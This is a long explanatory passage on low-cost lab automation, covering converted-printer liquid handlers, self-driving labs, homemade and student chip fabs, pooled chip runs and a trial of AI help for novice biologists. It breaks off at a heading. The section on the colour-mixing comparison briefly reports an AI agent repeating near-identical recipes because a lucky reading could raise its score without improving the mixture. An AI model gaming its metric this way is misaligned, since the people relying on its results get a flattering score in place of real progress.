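In *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling*, Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026) tested RAINBOT, a converted printer, by setting it to dispense 100 microlitres (a tenth of a millilitre) ten times. It delivered an average of 103.2 microlitres with a standard deviation of 8.2 microlitres, a coefficient of variation (CV) of 7.9%. The owner can correct the average but not the scatter, as with a precision stage.

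Scatter matters most when an experiment has many steps. If each of ten dilutions adds an independent error of 7.9%, the error in the final concentration is roughly

7.9% × √10 ≈ 25%

With a CV of 0.5% at each step, it would be less than 2%.

### From $1 million to a few hundred dollars

Liquid handlers from industrial suppliers such as Tecan and Hamilton start at about $50,000, and Logan and colleagues put the most expensive automation at $1 million. The American company Opentrons set out to undercut them with the OT-2, a benchtop robot with open-source software. Opentrons once advertised it as "starting at just $5,000", and Environmental Expert's *Opentrons* listed one with a pipette for $4,000. In 2022, *A low-cost genomics workflow enables isolate screening and strain-level analyses within microbiomes* put the cost of its OT-2 at under $10,000. By autumn 2026, according to Ayeche and colleagues,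 the robot cost $15,950 alone and at least $18,900 with a pipette.

The price has therefore risen to three to five times its early level, far more than inflation explains. Wright's law describes the cost of making something, and a company that makes more robots does not have to charge less for them. Opentrons' newer robot, the Flex, starts at $26,400. A Flex equipped to prepare DNA for sequencing cost $59,500 in a price list from Opentrons (2024), as much as some industrial machines.

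Researchers have published many cheaper designs. *Principles of computer-controlled linear motion applied to an open-source affordable liquid handler* (Florian, Odziomek and colleagues, 2020) describes OTTO, which costs $1,500 in parts. *Sidekick* (Keesey, LeSuer and Schrier, 2022) describes a robot of the same name that costs $710. In *Automated liquid handler from a 3D printer*, Kopyl, Yew and colleagues fitted hand pipettes to a hobby printer for $325. The cheapest of these designs, from *Ender3 3D printer kit transformed into open, programmable syringe pump set* (Baas and Saggiomo, 2021), is a set of three pumps built from a dismantled printer for about €170. The pumps deliver a steady flow but cannot move between wells.

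| Robot | Price | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tecan and Hamilton systems | $50,000 to $1 million | Factory-built |
| Opentrons Flex | $26,400 and up | Factory-built, up to 96 wells at once |
| OT-2 with one pipette | $18,900 and up | Factory-built, 1 to 1,000 microlitres, up to 8 wells at once |
| OTTO | $1,500 in parts | Open design with automatic pipetting |
| RAINBOT | $1,400 in parts | 100 to 1,000 microlitres, one well at a time |
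| Sidekick | $710 in parts | Four pumps that dispense in steps of 10 microlitres |
| Personal Automated Liquid Handler | $400 in parts | One pipette with adjustable volume |
| Kopyl and colleagues' conversion | $325 in parts | Hand pipettes on a printer |

The cheap robots are less consistent. The early OT-2 listing gave a coefficient of variation (CV) of under 0.5% at 100 microlitres, less than a fifteenth of RAINBOT's, but that is a seller's figure for ideal conditions. At 1,000 microlitres RAINBOT's CV falls to 1.1%, which is fine for many jobs. The OT-2 also performs poorly at tiny volumes. Opentrons' *OT-2 Robot* gives a precision of 5% and an accuracy of 15% at 1 microlitre.

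RAINBOT works at about a quarter of the OT-2's speed when the OT-2 uses a single-channel pipette. With an eight-channel pipette, the OT-2 can fill a 96-well plate in 12 transfers. RAINBOT needs 96 slower transfers, so it would take roughly 32 times as long.

### Three homemade robots

RAINBOT comes from a company in Qatar and universities in Doha and Toronto. It combines a $560 Elegoo printer, a $575 Eppendorf hand pipette and a $130 smartphone that measures colour. The other parts cost $135 in total, including one motor that presses the plunger and another that ejects the tip. The plates and racks sit in the same positions as on an OT-2, so the same experiments can run on either machine. People can watch and control the robot through a web browser.

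The duration of each press sets the volume, from 0.354 seconds for 100 microlitres to 1.236 seconds for 1,000. With the first timings, RAINBOT delivered between 8% and 59% too much, and the team corrected them by weighing water on a laboratory balance. Repeated doses from a good hand pipette usually vary by only about 1%, so most of RAINBOT's variation at small volumes probably comes from the timing.

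On the second day of tests, the team had to redo four of the 21 measurements because the robot had dispensed nothing once and too little once, and two washed tips still held drops of water. A technician would probably notice an empty well, but a robot running overnight would continue unless something checked its work.

The team ran its three main colour-matching experiments on an OT-2 because RAINBOT was too slow to finish them in two days. They argue that the results would carry over to RAINBOT because the volume errors change the colour less than other variations do. That is plausible, but nobody has yet repeated the experiments on RAINBOT. The company keeps its optimisation software and parts of the hardware proprietary, so the design is not open hardware.

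The second robot, built by students at the University of Toronto, does electrochemistry, which is useful for studying corrosion and battery materials. Irving (2025) reports in *Low-cost, open-source robotic system could make self-driving labs more accessible* that it cost under $500. It uses a printer's frame, aquarium pumps to move liquid and a gripper to move electrodes. The most expensive part of such a system is usually the potentiostat, which controls the voltage between electrodes and measures the current. Commercial ones can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but another Toronto group had already designed a cheap one that the students could use.

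Kyrylo Kalashnikov began the project after his first year at university and worked on it until he graduated. A fellow student, Robert Hou, helped him later. The first version was made of Lego, and three more followed. At $20 an hour, 500 hours of the students' time would have been worth $10,000, twenty times the cost of the parts. Someone who copies the robot can avoid most of that work because the students put the design files and software online for free.

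Other researchers have combined the cheap frame with more expensive instruments. The robot in *Materials Acceleration Platform for Electrochemistry* (2026) also uses a converted printer, but it has ten commercial pumps and a commercial potentiostat that controls eight experiments separately. The printer is a small part of the cost of such a machine.

The third robot has the best evidence that a cheap liquid handler can do real biology. Naranbat, Phelps and colleagues (2025) built the Personal Automated Liquid Handler for about $400 and describe it in *How to convert a 3D printer to a personal automated liquid handler*. According to Baas and colleagues, an earlier conversion could dispense only a volume set by hand, whereas this one adjusts the volume and changes tips automatically. It can also warm samples with the printer's heaters.

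Naranbat and colleagues compared the robot with manual work on common DNA procedures. When it extracted DNA from blood, the average yield was almost the same as by hand and varied about half as much. When it copied and purified short pieces of DNA, it produced more than twice as much as a person did, but less consistently. For the longer of two pieces, the robot's yield was 3.74 ± 2.13 nanograms per microlitre, compared with 1.51 ± 0.15 by hand. If the ± values are standard deviations, the coefficients of variation are 57% and 10%. The robot can do the work, but its owner would have to check the results.

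Tom's Hardware's *Modified Ender 3 becomes a $450 bioprinter* reported in November 2026 that microbiologists at the University of Rochester had converted a printer to print living bacteria. Machines that do this usually cost over $100,000, but researchers had already been making cheap bioprinters by converting printers since at least 2016.

### Letting software choose the next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, software runs the equipment and decides what to try next. Ayeche and colleagues used one to try to match a shade called grass green. Each recipe divided ten equal portions among red, yellow and blue food colouring and water, with at most five portions of any one, so there were 146 possible recipes. The software proposed a recipe and the robot mixed it. The phone's camera measured the colour, and the software calculated how far it was from the target. The software then updated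 a statistical model that predicted the result of every untried recipe and how uncertain each prediction was. After every three mixtures, it used the model to propose three more.

This method is called Bayesian optimisation. One common way to choose a recipe is by its expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, best distance so far − new distance)

The average weights each possible result by the probability that the model assigns it. Suppose that the best mixture so far is 10 units from the target. The model predicts a distance of 9 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 11 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 5. Recipe A will almost certainly be a little better, and its expected improvement is about 1.0. Recipe B will probably be worse but might be much better, and its expected improvement is about 1.5. The software therefore tries B.

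For grass green, the software began with six recipes spread across the range of possible mixtures, and the best was 43 units from the target. The model then guided 18 more trials, and the best came within 1.6. Packaging companies often accept a difference of 2, while car makers may want 0.5. The result missed the team's own tolerance of 1.1, mainly because the mixing or the camera's readings had shifted since the team set the target. When the robot remixed the exact target recipe, the color came out 3.6 units away.

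An earlier run on RAINBOT itself is weaker evidence for the software. The third of its six starting recipes came within 2.4 units of a different target green, and none of the 21 later trials came closer.

AI agents can also choose the experiments, as GPT-5 has done at the much larger automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian optimisation with an agent on the same colour-mixing robot. The agent was the language model Claude Opus 5, which could write and run its own analysis code. Its instructions labelled the inputs x and the outputs y, so it could not use what it knew about colour.

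The robot, a commercial model from Trilobio, mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each method had 48 attempts to match each of three targets. The six runs took about four hours each, and nobody had to intervene.

| Target | Attempts needed by Bayesian optimisation | Attempts needed by the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
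| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent did better every time, but part of its lead may come from how it started. The Bayesian method had to begin with 12 random mixtures, while the agent chose to begin with five informative samples, one with equal parts of every liquid and then each liquid alone. This difference could account for up to seven of the 11 fewer attempts the agent needed on each of the first two targets. Each method also had only one run per target, so luck may have mattered.

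The agent's model fees came to about $7 per run. On the first two targets, the agent saved about 50 minutes of robot time, which is worth little when the ingredients are food colouring and water. Such savings could be worth much more if each attempt used an expensive catalyst or took a day.

Once the agent had attributed the remaining error to noise, it kept repeating nearly identical recipes, because a lucky reading could improve its score without improving the mixture. Judging each recipe by the average of several measurements would remove this incentive. Measuring only three wavelengths was also a limitation, as the two methods' best mixtures for the second target had similar readings but looked different in photographs.

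### Frugal twins

A "frugal twin" is a cheap version of an expensive automated system with the same main functions. In *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers*, Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025) give the example of Archerfish, a printer converted for about $500 that produces up to 250 material compositions a minute. Commercial systems for this kind of work often cost more than $100,000. Xu and colleagues call this a hundredfold saving, although their figures imply a factor of at least 200. This compares only prices, and Archerfish's high output does not show that it matches commercial systems in accuracy, reliability or range of materials.

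Xu and colleagues' own frugal twin works on a polymer that turns cloudy above a certain temperature. Adding salt changes that temperature, and they wanted it to be 26 °C. The robot mixes salt solutions, heats the samples and detects the clouding with an LED and a light sensor. After 13 starting measurements, the next three recipes turned cloudy at 24.6, 25.8 and 26.1 °C. A cheap system can do this job well because a cheap sensor is enough to detect clouding.

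Chemists often need expensive instruments to identify the molecules a reaction has produced. *A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboChem-Flex, a system the team built for about $5,000. The parts for their previous system had cost about $50,000. RoboChem-Flex pushes small slugs of liquid through a tube and can run many kinds of reaction. For one light-driven reaction, it found conditions that gave a 70% yield in two minutes. Earlier researchers had reported yields of 71% in five hours and 64% in three minutes.

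However, neither price includes the most expensive component, an instrument that identifies molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). If a laboratory also had to buy a $60,000 instrument, the two systems would cost $110,000 and $65,000, a saving of 41% instead of 90%. The $5,000 version avoids this cost by collecting samples for a person to take to an instrument that the department already owns. The University of Amsterdam (2026), where the team works, says this makes the system suitable for laboratories of any size. But the system cannot run by itself all night, because someone has to carry the samples and enter the results. A laboratory with no instrument to share also gains much less.

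The team also built a cheap instrument that identifies molecules from scattered laser light. Its readings were noisier than a commercial instrument's, so the software accounted for the likely error when choosing experiments. Better software can therefore partly compensate for a cheap sensor, but the yield estimate was still uncertain by 10 percentage points.

### What the parts lists leave out

Many quoted prices exclude equipment that the builders already had. *A user's guide to your first self-driving liquid handling lab* gives a total of under $1,000, but leaves out a syringe pump, an electronic pipette and a light-measuring instrument because most laboratories own them. RAINBOT's parts list includes its pipette but not the balance that the team used to calibrate it. A university laboratory may have all this equipment, but a hobbyist probably doesn't.

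Quoted costs usually leave out labour too. *A Purpose-Built Open Source Liquid Handler for Industry-Class Automated Experiments* reports that two team members built a copy of their robot in about a week. If that took 80 hours at $50 an hour, the labour was worth $4,000. If RAINBOT took as long to build, it would cost $5,400 including labour, compared with $19,400 for an OT-2 that takes ten hours to set up. RAINBOT would still be 72% cheaper, so labour matters less here than it did for Pearce's $240 microscope.

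Faults could use up the remaining $14,000 saving, which would pay for 280 hours of work. Over five years, RAINBOT would lose its cost advantage if it needed just over an hour more attention a week than the OT-2. Both robots also use disposable tips. Using a rack of 96 every working day, at ten cents a tip, would add $12,000 to the cost of either robot over five years and reduce the percentage saving to 45%.

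The time it takes to build a robot depends heavily on its instructions. *Open-source personal pipetting robots with live-cell incubation and microscopy compatibility* reports that inexperienced users quickly assembled PHIL, a small robot that fits on a microscope, but that several other cheap designs still require a lot of programming. Baas and colleagues warn that many published robots lack a full assembly guide. As Collins found with lasers, a published description may leave out something the original builders no longer think about.

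Some tasks remain difficult for any robot that a small laboratory could afford. Gaulin's *How Self-Driving Labs Can Cut Automation Costs by 90 Percent* lists solids, air-sensitive chemistry and extremely harsh conditions among the limits of cheap modular systems. Powders clump, stick to surfaces and block tubes, and a robot usually has to weigh each dose because it cannot measure powder with a pipette. Liquids can also cause blockages, as when protein came out of solution and partly clogged the tubing in one of Pilon and colleagues' experiments. Their system feeds inert gas into sealed vials, which protects many chemicals from air, but the most sensitive ones need a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. Very hot, corrosive or high-pressure reactions need stronger materials than printed plastic.

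### Sharing instructions between robots

A robot is more useful if its owner can run experiments that other people have already worked out. PyLabRobot is free software that lets people program liquid handlers from different manufacturers in Python. It also works with the open robot that took two people a week to build. The robot's designers used it to keep about 200 cultures of microbes growing at steady densities by repeatedly measuring and diluting them. Another laboratory could start from the same code, but it would have to adapt the plate positions and check the volumes, because a robot with a CV of 8% may spoil an experiment that worked on one with a CV of 0.5%.

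Shared designs and software also make the robots hard to control. A government could ask Opentrons, Tecan and Hamilton who their customers are, but that would not reveal who had bought a printer and a pipette to build their own. It would have a better chance of monitoring the more unusual chemicals and biological materials that people put in the robots.

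## Making chips at home and in student workshops

Chip-making is the hardest test of the claim that cheap tools spread advanced capabilities, because one speck of dust can ruin a whole chip, whereas a pipetting robot that misses a well spoils only one sample. Students have still made working transistors with a $3,000 version of the lithography stepper, a machine that only chip manufacturers and a few research centres owned around 1990. The students' transistors are about as small as the industry's were in the mid-1970s.

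### How to make a transistor

A transistor is an electrical switch. In the type that student workshops make, called NMOS, current flows between two regions of silicon, the source and the drain. A positive voltage on a third part, the gate, turns the current on by attracting electrons into the gap between the source and drain. A thin layer of oxide insulates the gate from the silicon. The gate length is roughly the distance the current crosses, and shorter gates allow smaller, faster transistors.

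In outline, the maker starts with a silicon wafer covered in oxide and works through these steps:

1. Coat the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light, and spin it to spread the liquid into an even film.
2. Expose the film to a pattern of ultraviolet light.
3. Develop it in a solution that washes away the exposed parts.
4. Etch away the oxide that the photoresist no longer covers.
5. Dope the bare silicon by heating it in a furnace with phosphorus or boron, which changes how it conducts and forms the source and drain.
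6. Add a layer of metal, then coat, expose, develop and etch again to turn the metal into wires.

Each new pattern has to line up with the ones already on the wafer, because a contact that lands beside the drain leaves the transistor unconnected. Each added step also makes failure more likely. If each step works 99% of the time, a process with 66 steps succeeds about half the time. A modern factory's process can have over 1,000 steps, and at the same rate a 1,000-step process would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

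### Sam Zeloof's garage

Sam Zeloof built his first chip in his parents' garage in New Jersey and announced it in 2018, during his last year of high school. Another hobbyist, Jeri Ellsworth, had already made transistors at home and wired them together by hand. Zeloof wanted to make several on one piece of silicon by lithography, as factories do. According to Zeloof's *Second IC*, his Z1 chip had six transistors with gates 175 micrometres long. Making it took 66 steps and about 12 hours, and up to 80% of the chips worked. By July 2019 he had made a separate transistor with a gate of about 4.5 micrometres.

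Zeloof's second chip, the Z2 of August 2021, had 100 transistors with 10-micrometre gates. The transistors switched on at 1.1 volts, low enough to work with ordinary electronics, while his older ones needed more than 10. Reports of a 1,200-transistor chip refer to twelve Z2s on one piece of silicon. Zeloof had made 15 Z2s when he described them. He knew that one worked completely and that about 80% of the transistors worked in at least two others, but he had not collected proper figures for yield, the share of chips that work.

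Zeloof relied on broken and donated equipment. *Student Creates First Homebrew Dual Differential Amplifier IC* says he bought broken machines on eBay and repaired them. A friend found a broken electron microscope for inspecting the chips, and they got it working with $1,000 and a lot of time, according to PC Perspective's *At 22 Sam Zeloof Has Hand Built A 1200 Transistor Chip* (2022). Someone donated the machine that attaches fine wires to a finished chip.

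He also bought part of the transistor ready-made. Depositing the silicon for the gates usually requires silane, a toxic and explosive gas. Zeloof avoided it by buying 25 wafers on eBay, for $45, on which a factory had already deposited the gate oxide and the silicon above it. The oxide is the most fragile layer in the transistor, so the factory had done some of the most delicate work.

Photoresist was harder to get. It can cost $8,000 a gallon, and Zeloof found that suppliers would not ship even a sample to a home address. He spent about two weeks trying to make his own from a 1950s recipe but did not finish. Electropages' *Sam Zeloof’s 1000 transistor DIY chip* (2021) concluded that chips like his were still far out of reach for most people.

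### The $3,000 stepper

Zeloof later studied at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he and two other students, Elio Bourcart and Alexander Hakim, started Hacker Fab in 2023. It publishes designs for chip-making tools so that other universities can copy them. Gonzalez, Bourcart and colleagues (2026) describe the project's best-documented tool in *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication*.

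A conventional stepper shines light through a mask, a plate with the circuit pattern on it. Masks are expensive and slow to make, and each one prints only one pattern. The Hacker Fab stepper replaces the mask with a digital projector that has a 1,920 × 1,080 array of tiny mirrors. The user loads an image on a computer, the mirrors form the pattern, and a microscope lens shrinks it to 1.04 × 0.58 mm on the chip. The team replaced the projector's blue light with a near-ultraviolet LED because photoresist responds better to it.

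Each exposure takes eight seconds. The stepper needs at least 166 exposures to cover the largest sample that fits, which is 1 cm square. That takes at least 22 minutes per layer, plus the time to move and focus.

The wavelength of the light and the lens limit the finest detail:

smallest detail = 0.61 × wavelength / numerical aperture = 0.61 × 410 nm / 0.25 ≈ 1,000 nm

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The team achieved 2 micrometres, twice the theoretical limit.

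An improved version of the Open Micro-Manipulator moves the chip. Gonzalez and colleagues tested it with 652 moves, including some of zero length to measure the error of the test itself. Repeated moves agreed to within a few tenths of a micrometre. But the distance was usually wrong by a few percent, and on longer moves by up to about 9%, so a 250-micrometre move could miss by more than 20 micrometres. Because the error is repeatable, calibration might remove most of it, but the team has not tried that yet.

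The software can partly compensate by using an AI model to find the previous layer's alignment marks in a camera image of the chip, then shifting and rotating the next pattern to match. Simpler programs kept mixing up repeated shapes. Fully automatic alignment of several layers is still unfinished.

| | Hacker Fab stepper | Commercial Heidelberg µMLA |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $3,000 in parts | $100,000 and up |
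| Finest detail | 2 micrometres | 1 micrometre |
| Alignment between layers | 5 micrometres | 0.5 micrometres |

The stepper costs about a thirtieth as much and draws details only twice as coarse, but its alignment is ten times worse. The paper's abstract mentions "sub-micron" alignment, which fits the stage's repeatability but not the overall result. Suppose a metal contact 2 micrometres wide has to land on a pad. If the layers can be out by 5 micrometres in any direction, the pad must be

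2 + 5 + 5 = 12 micrometres

wide to be sure of catching it. With the commercial machine, 3 micrometres would be enough, so the pad could take up a sixteenth of the area. Better alignment would therefore let students fit many more transistors on a chip even if the lens stayed the same.

### What the student workshops have made

The Carnegie Mellon workshop has used the stepper to make hundreds of devices, including transistors with 5-micrometre gates. Hacker Fab counted seven workshops in March 2026 and said more were on the way. The University of Waterloo in Canada and the University of California, Irvine have built copies of the stepper, which is good evidence that other people can reproduce the tool. Reproducing the chips has been slower.

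Students at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay founded their workshop in August 2025 and captured their first micrometre-scale patterns that December. Bellare's *HackerFab IITB* reports a pattern with 1-micrometre features and working capacitors with the same layered structure as a transistor's gate. Backlist's *IIT Bombay undergrads are building a semiconductor fab from scratch* reports that after ten months the students were still approaching their first complete transistor. At the University of Illinois, students first projected a pattern onto a wafer in spring 2025 and were still developing their process a year later, according to Illinois MicroTech's *HackerFab*. The Waterloo Hacker Fab aims to make chips with 10-micrometre gates in 24 hours.

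Hacker Fab's founders expected this. In *Hacker Fab*, a set of slides by Bourcart and Hakim, they warn that the next workshop's chips won't work the first time because "there are parameters you don’t know exist until someone else tries to replicate". Collins found the same with lasers. The founders' remedy is to publish the debugging as well as the finished design, and to collect data from every workshop's machines in one database. Bellare says that people around the world have given the Bombay students know-how that nobody had written down. If these methods work, each new workshop should reach its first transistor sooner than the last.

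The stepper is also a small part of the cost of a workshop. Hacker Fab's documentation lists these prices:

| Equipment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lithography stepper | $3,015 |
| Spin coater and tube furnace | $400 |
| Plasma etcher | $17,400 |
| Thermal evaporator, for adding metal | $15,000 |
| Sputtering system, for adding thin layers | $18,400 |
| Probe station and electrical tester | $16,600 |
| Hot plate, piezo positioner and plating equipment | $1,125 |
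| Total | $71,940 |

A free stepper would save only 4% of this total. Leaving out the sputtering system could cut the total to about $53,500, but most of that would still go on equipment that nobody has yet made cheap. Carnegie Mellon's workshop had cost $70,000 by 2023. In 2024 the project was aiming for a design that would cost less than $10,000 and make chips with 1,000 transistors (Hacker Fab, 2024).

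These figures exclude labour. Bourcart and Hakim calculated that 30 students doing four hours of homework a week for 14 weeks would supply 1,680 hours each semester. At $20 an hour, that work would be worth $33,600, nearly half the price of the equipment. Once the workshop is running, a batch of transistors takes about ten hours, including four hours of active work.

### Why a larger chip is so much harder

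These workshops are further behind the industry than their gate lengths alone indicate. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had the same 10-micrometre gates as Zeloof's Z2 but about 23 times as many transistors.

| Chip | Gate length | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Zeloof's Z1, 2018 | 175 micrometres | 6 |
| Zeloof's Z2, 2021 | 10 micrometres | 100 |
| Intel 4004, 1971 | 10 micrometres | about 2,300 |
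| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | roughly 0.02 micrometres | 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon |

The Nvidia processor holds about three million times as many transistors per square millimetre as a Z2. Zeloof could have packed his transistors more tightly if he hadn't left room for large metal pads to test them. But a bigger circuit would have been much more likely to contain a fatal defect.

If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

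yield = e^(−defect density × area)

The Z2 has an area of 2.4 square millimetres. Suppose that only one of the 15 worked, a yield of about 7%. The formula then gives a density of 1.13 fatal defects per square millimetre. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres, five times as much, so it would work only if five areas the size of a Z2 were all free of defects:

(1/15)^5 ≈ 1 in 760,000

To get half of such chips to work, Zeloof would have had to cut the defect density by about 95%.

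A mature industrial process might have around 0.001 fatal defects per square millimetre. The table compares that with the homemade process.

| Chip area | Homemade yield | Industrial yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 square millimetres | 7% | 99.8% |
| 12 square millimetres | about 0.0001% | 99% |
| 100 square millimetres | practically zero | 90% |
| 800 square millimetres | practically zero | 45% |

The formula probably underestimates the chance that a large homemade chip will work, because real defects tend to cluster. The same number of defects then leaves more chips with none. In two of the Z2s, about a fifth of the transistors failed, which suggests that one problem, such as a badly aligned layer, often spoiled many at once. Even so, making a processor is much harder for a student than making one good transistor.

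Large chips are expensive for factories too. Live in the Future, a commentary site, puts the price of a wafer from the newest "2-nanometre" process at $30,000. (The name is a marketing label, and the gates are several times longer than 2 nanometres.) A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres or 64 of 800. With the industrial yields above, a working small chip costs about $52 and a working large one about $1,040, which is twenty times as much for eight times the area. Manufacturers reduce the loss by switching off the faulty parts of a large chip and selling it as a slower model.

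The same site puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at $28 billion. Less advanced factories are expensive too. Japan is putting up to $21 billion into two factories for GlobalFoundries, which does not make the most advanced chips (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). Money doesn't guarantee success. Japan's Rapidus is the first new company in decades to attempt leading-edge chips. By July 2026 it had made a 2-nanometre prototype but had no firm order for large volumes (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*).

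### Companies that build small fabs

Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi in 2022 to make small chip factories, or fabs. In July 2026 they renamed it Fab2 and moved its headquarters to Texas. The company builds all its own tools, including pumps and valves, and plans to mass-produce complete fabs that can turn a design into a prototype within hours (Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*). The article says that Zeloof's garage chips had features of about 300 nanometres, but in his own account he reports no gate shorter than about 4,500 nanometres.

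Fab2 uses electron-beam lithography, which steers a fine beam across the photoresist and draws the pattern directly. Zeloof had tried this in his garage by modifying his electron microscope. It can draw much finer lines than a projector can, and it needs no mask, but it is slow:

time = area × dose / beam current

The dose is the electric charge required per unit of area. With a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a beam of 10 nanoamps, exposing one square centimetre takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. At that speed a full 300 mm wafer would take over 80 days. The method therefore suits prototypes much better than mass production.

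Quick prototypes could still be valuable. Live in the Future says that a complex chip often takes three to seven attempts, and that a conventional manufacturer takes 12 to 16 weeks for each one. Five attempts would therefore take more than a year. If Fab2 can cut the wait to a day, designers can try riskier ideas, just as the owner of a cheap microscope can.

Investors evidently think it can. In September 2026 Fab2 raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.7 billion, although it had not disclosed its yields, its revenue or whether it had delivered a single fab (Simplify's *Fab2* gives the valuation and lists the missing information). The funding is poor evidence that small fabs work, though it does show how much people would like them to.

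InchFab, which MIT graduate Mitchell Hsing founded with several colleagues, sells fabs about the size of a shipping container for $5 million to $15 million and already has customers in fields such as medical sensors, aerospace and photonics (TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done*). These customers need small numbers of unusual chips and can often manage without the smallest transistors. InchFab began with one-inch wafers, but they were hard to buy and had to be cut by hand from larger ones, so it settled on four-inch wafers.

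Critics doubt that small fabs can compete on price because a four-inch wafer has about a ninth of the area of a 300 mm one. Hsing replies that keeping a fab busy matters more than the size of its wafers. If a $10 million fab lasts ten years and processes 100 wafers a year, each wafer has to cover $10,000 of the purchase price. At 2,000 wafers a year, that falls to $500. This is a fair argument for specialised chips, where a large factory might struggle to fill its machines. It doesn't help with advanced processors, and Hsing accepts that lithography is still the company's main limitation.

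Governments might still be able to control small fabs. According to an Atomic Semi job advertisement, the work involves technology under American export controls, and a government could ask a company selling million-dollar fabs who its customers are. Hacker Fab's designs are already free online, but the transistors made with them are like those of the 1970s. The most advanced chips still require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which Bourcart and Hakim price at $300 million and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

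### Renting a share of a factory

People can get a chip of their own design made without their own fab by joining a pooled production run. Many designers share one set of masks and one batch of wafers. If a run costs $100,000 and 500 people take part, each pays $200.

For a long time, hobbyists could not easily use such runs. Manufacturing was expensive and the process design kit was secret, according to Raspberry Pi Official Magazine. The kit is the set of files a designer needs to turn a circuit into a layout that a particular factory can make, and factories gave it only to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. Google, Efabless and the manufacturer SkyWater removed both obstacles by publishing a design kit and running a programme in which Google paid for everything. The programme had attracted about 240 open-source projects by August 2022, according to an article reposted on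 The Mail Archive (2022).

Tiny Tapeout divides a chip into small tiles and sells them separately. In 2023 a tile cost about $100, so the $71,940 on Hacker Fab's equipment list would have bought more than 700. For larger designs, the wafer.space service offered 1,000 copies of a 20-square-millimetre chip for $7,000 in 2025.

For the money, the buyer gets a far more complex circuit than any home workshop has made. *Pure Silicon Demo Coding* (2025) describes one person's Tiny Tapeout design, which uses about 4,000 logic gates to display an animation with scrolling text, without a processor or memory. A simple gate typically takes four transistors, so the design has roughly 16,000 transistors, or 160 times as many as a Z2. The designer still had to simplify the lettering to make it fit.

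Pooled production has spread chip design much further than homemade fabs have. By late April 2026, the engineering society IEEE had 1,875 active participants in its open-source chip programme, according to Guarin, one of its directors, while Hacker Fab had seven workshops. In the IEEE's plan for universities, students design a chip in one term and test the manufactured chip in the next. LibreCores (2026) describes a student team that already takes undergraduates through the whole process with Tiny Tapeout. Not every participant will finish a working chip, but they can start without learning to handle photoresist.

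However, these students learn to design chips, not to make them. Anyone who wants to try a new material or change how a transistor works usually has to do it in a laboratory, because a pooled run offers everyone the same process. In a workshop, students can also test a small change the same day instead of waiting months.

Designers who rent access to a chip factory also depend on the companies between them and the manufacturer. When Efabless shut down in 2025, Tiny Tapeout had to find other ways to get its chips made. The manufacturer receives every design before production and can refuse to make it, much as a mail-order workshop can refuse to print a part.

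## Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Students who download Hacker Fab's designs still have to work out for themselves why their first chips fail. An experienced colleague would help them find the cause faster, and AI might now take the colleague's place. It could answer a beginner's questions at the bench, or run the equipment so that the beginner has less to learn. Researchers tried both in 2025 and 2026, and so far AI has helped more by running equipment than by giving advice.

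### Beginners with and without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI advice in a working biology laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, so for most of it the best models were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the end.

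All participants took a four-hour course in using AI, then had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were to measure liquids with a pipette, grow human cells, assemble DNA, get cells to produce a harmless virus, and measure RNA. Participants received no biology training beyond safety. They knew what they had to produce, but had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

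| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who came to at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people finished the central tasks that we can learn little about AI from the first row. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate with AI that is a quarter of the rate without it to one that is 2.6 times as high. The team had planned the trial around success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The evidence that AI helped people grow cells is better. Chance could still explain the difference among all participants (P = 0.059), but is less likely to explain it among those who attended regularly (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

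Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the AI group. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but not to have helped many more of them finish.

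The trial also provides evidence on the older argument about skill. Every participant had free equipment and materials and about 150 hours, but only nine of the 153 finished the central tasks, which supports the scholars who think equipment is rarely the main obstacle. But more than half of the people without AI used videos and web pages to learn to grow cells, which experts had expected to depend on tacit knowledge that biologists normally get from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Neither group had a human teacher, so nobody knows how much better a taught group would have done.

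### Why good answers produced few results

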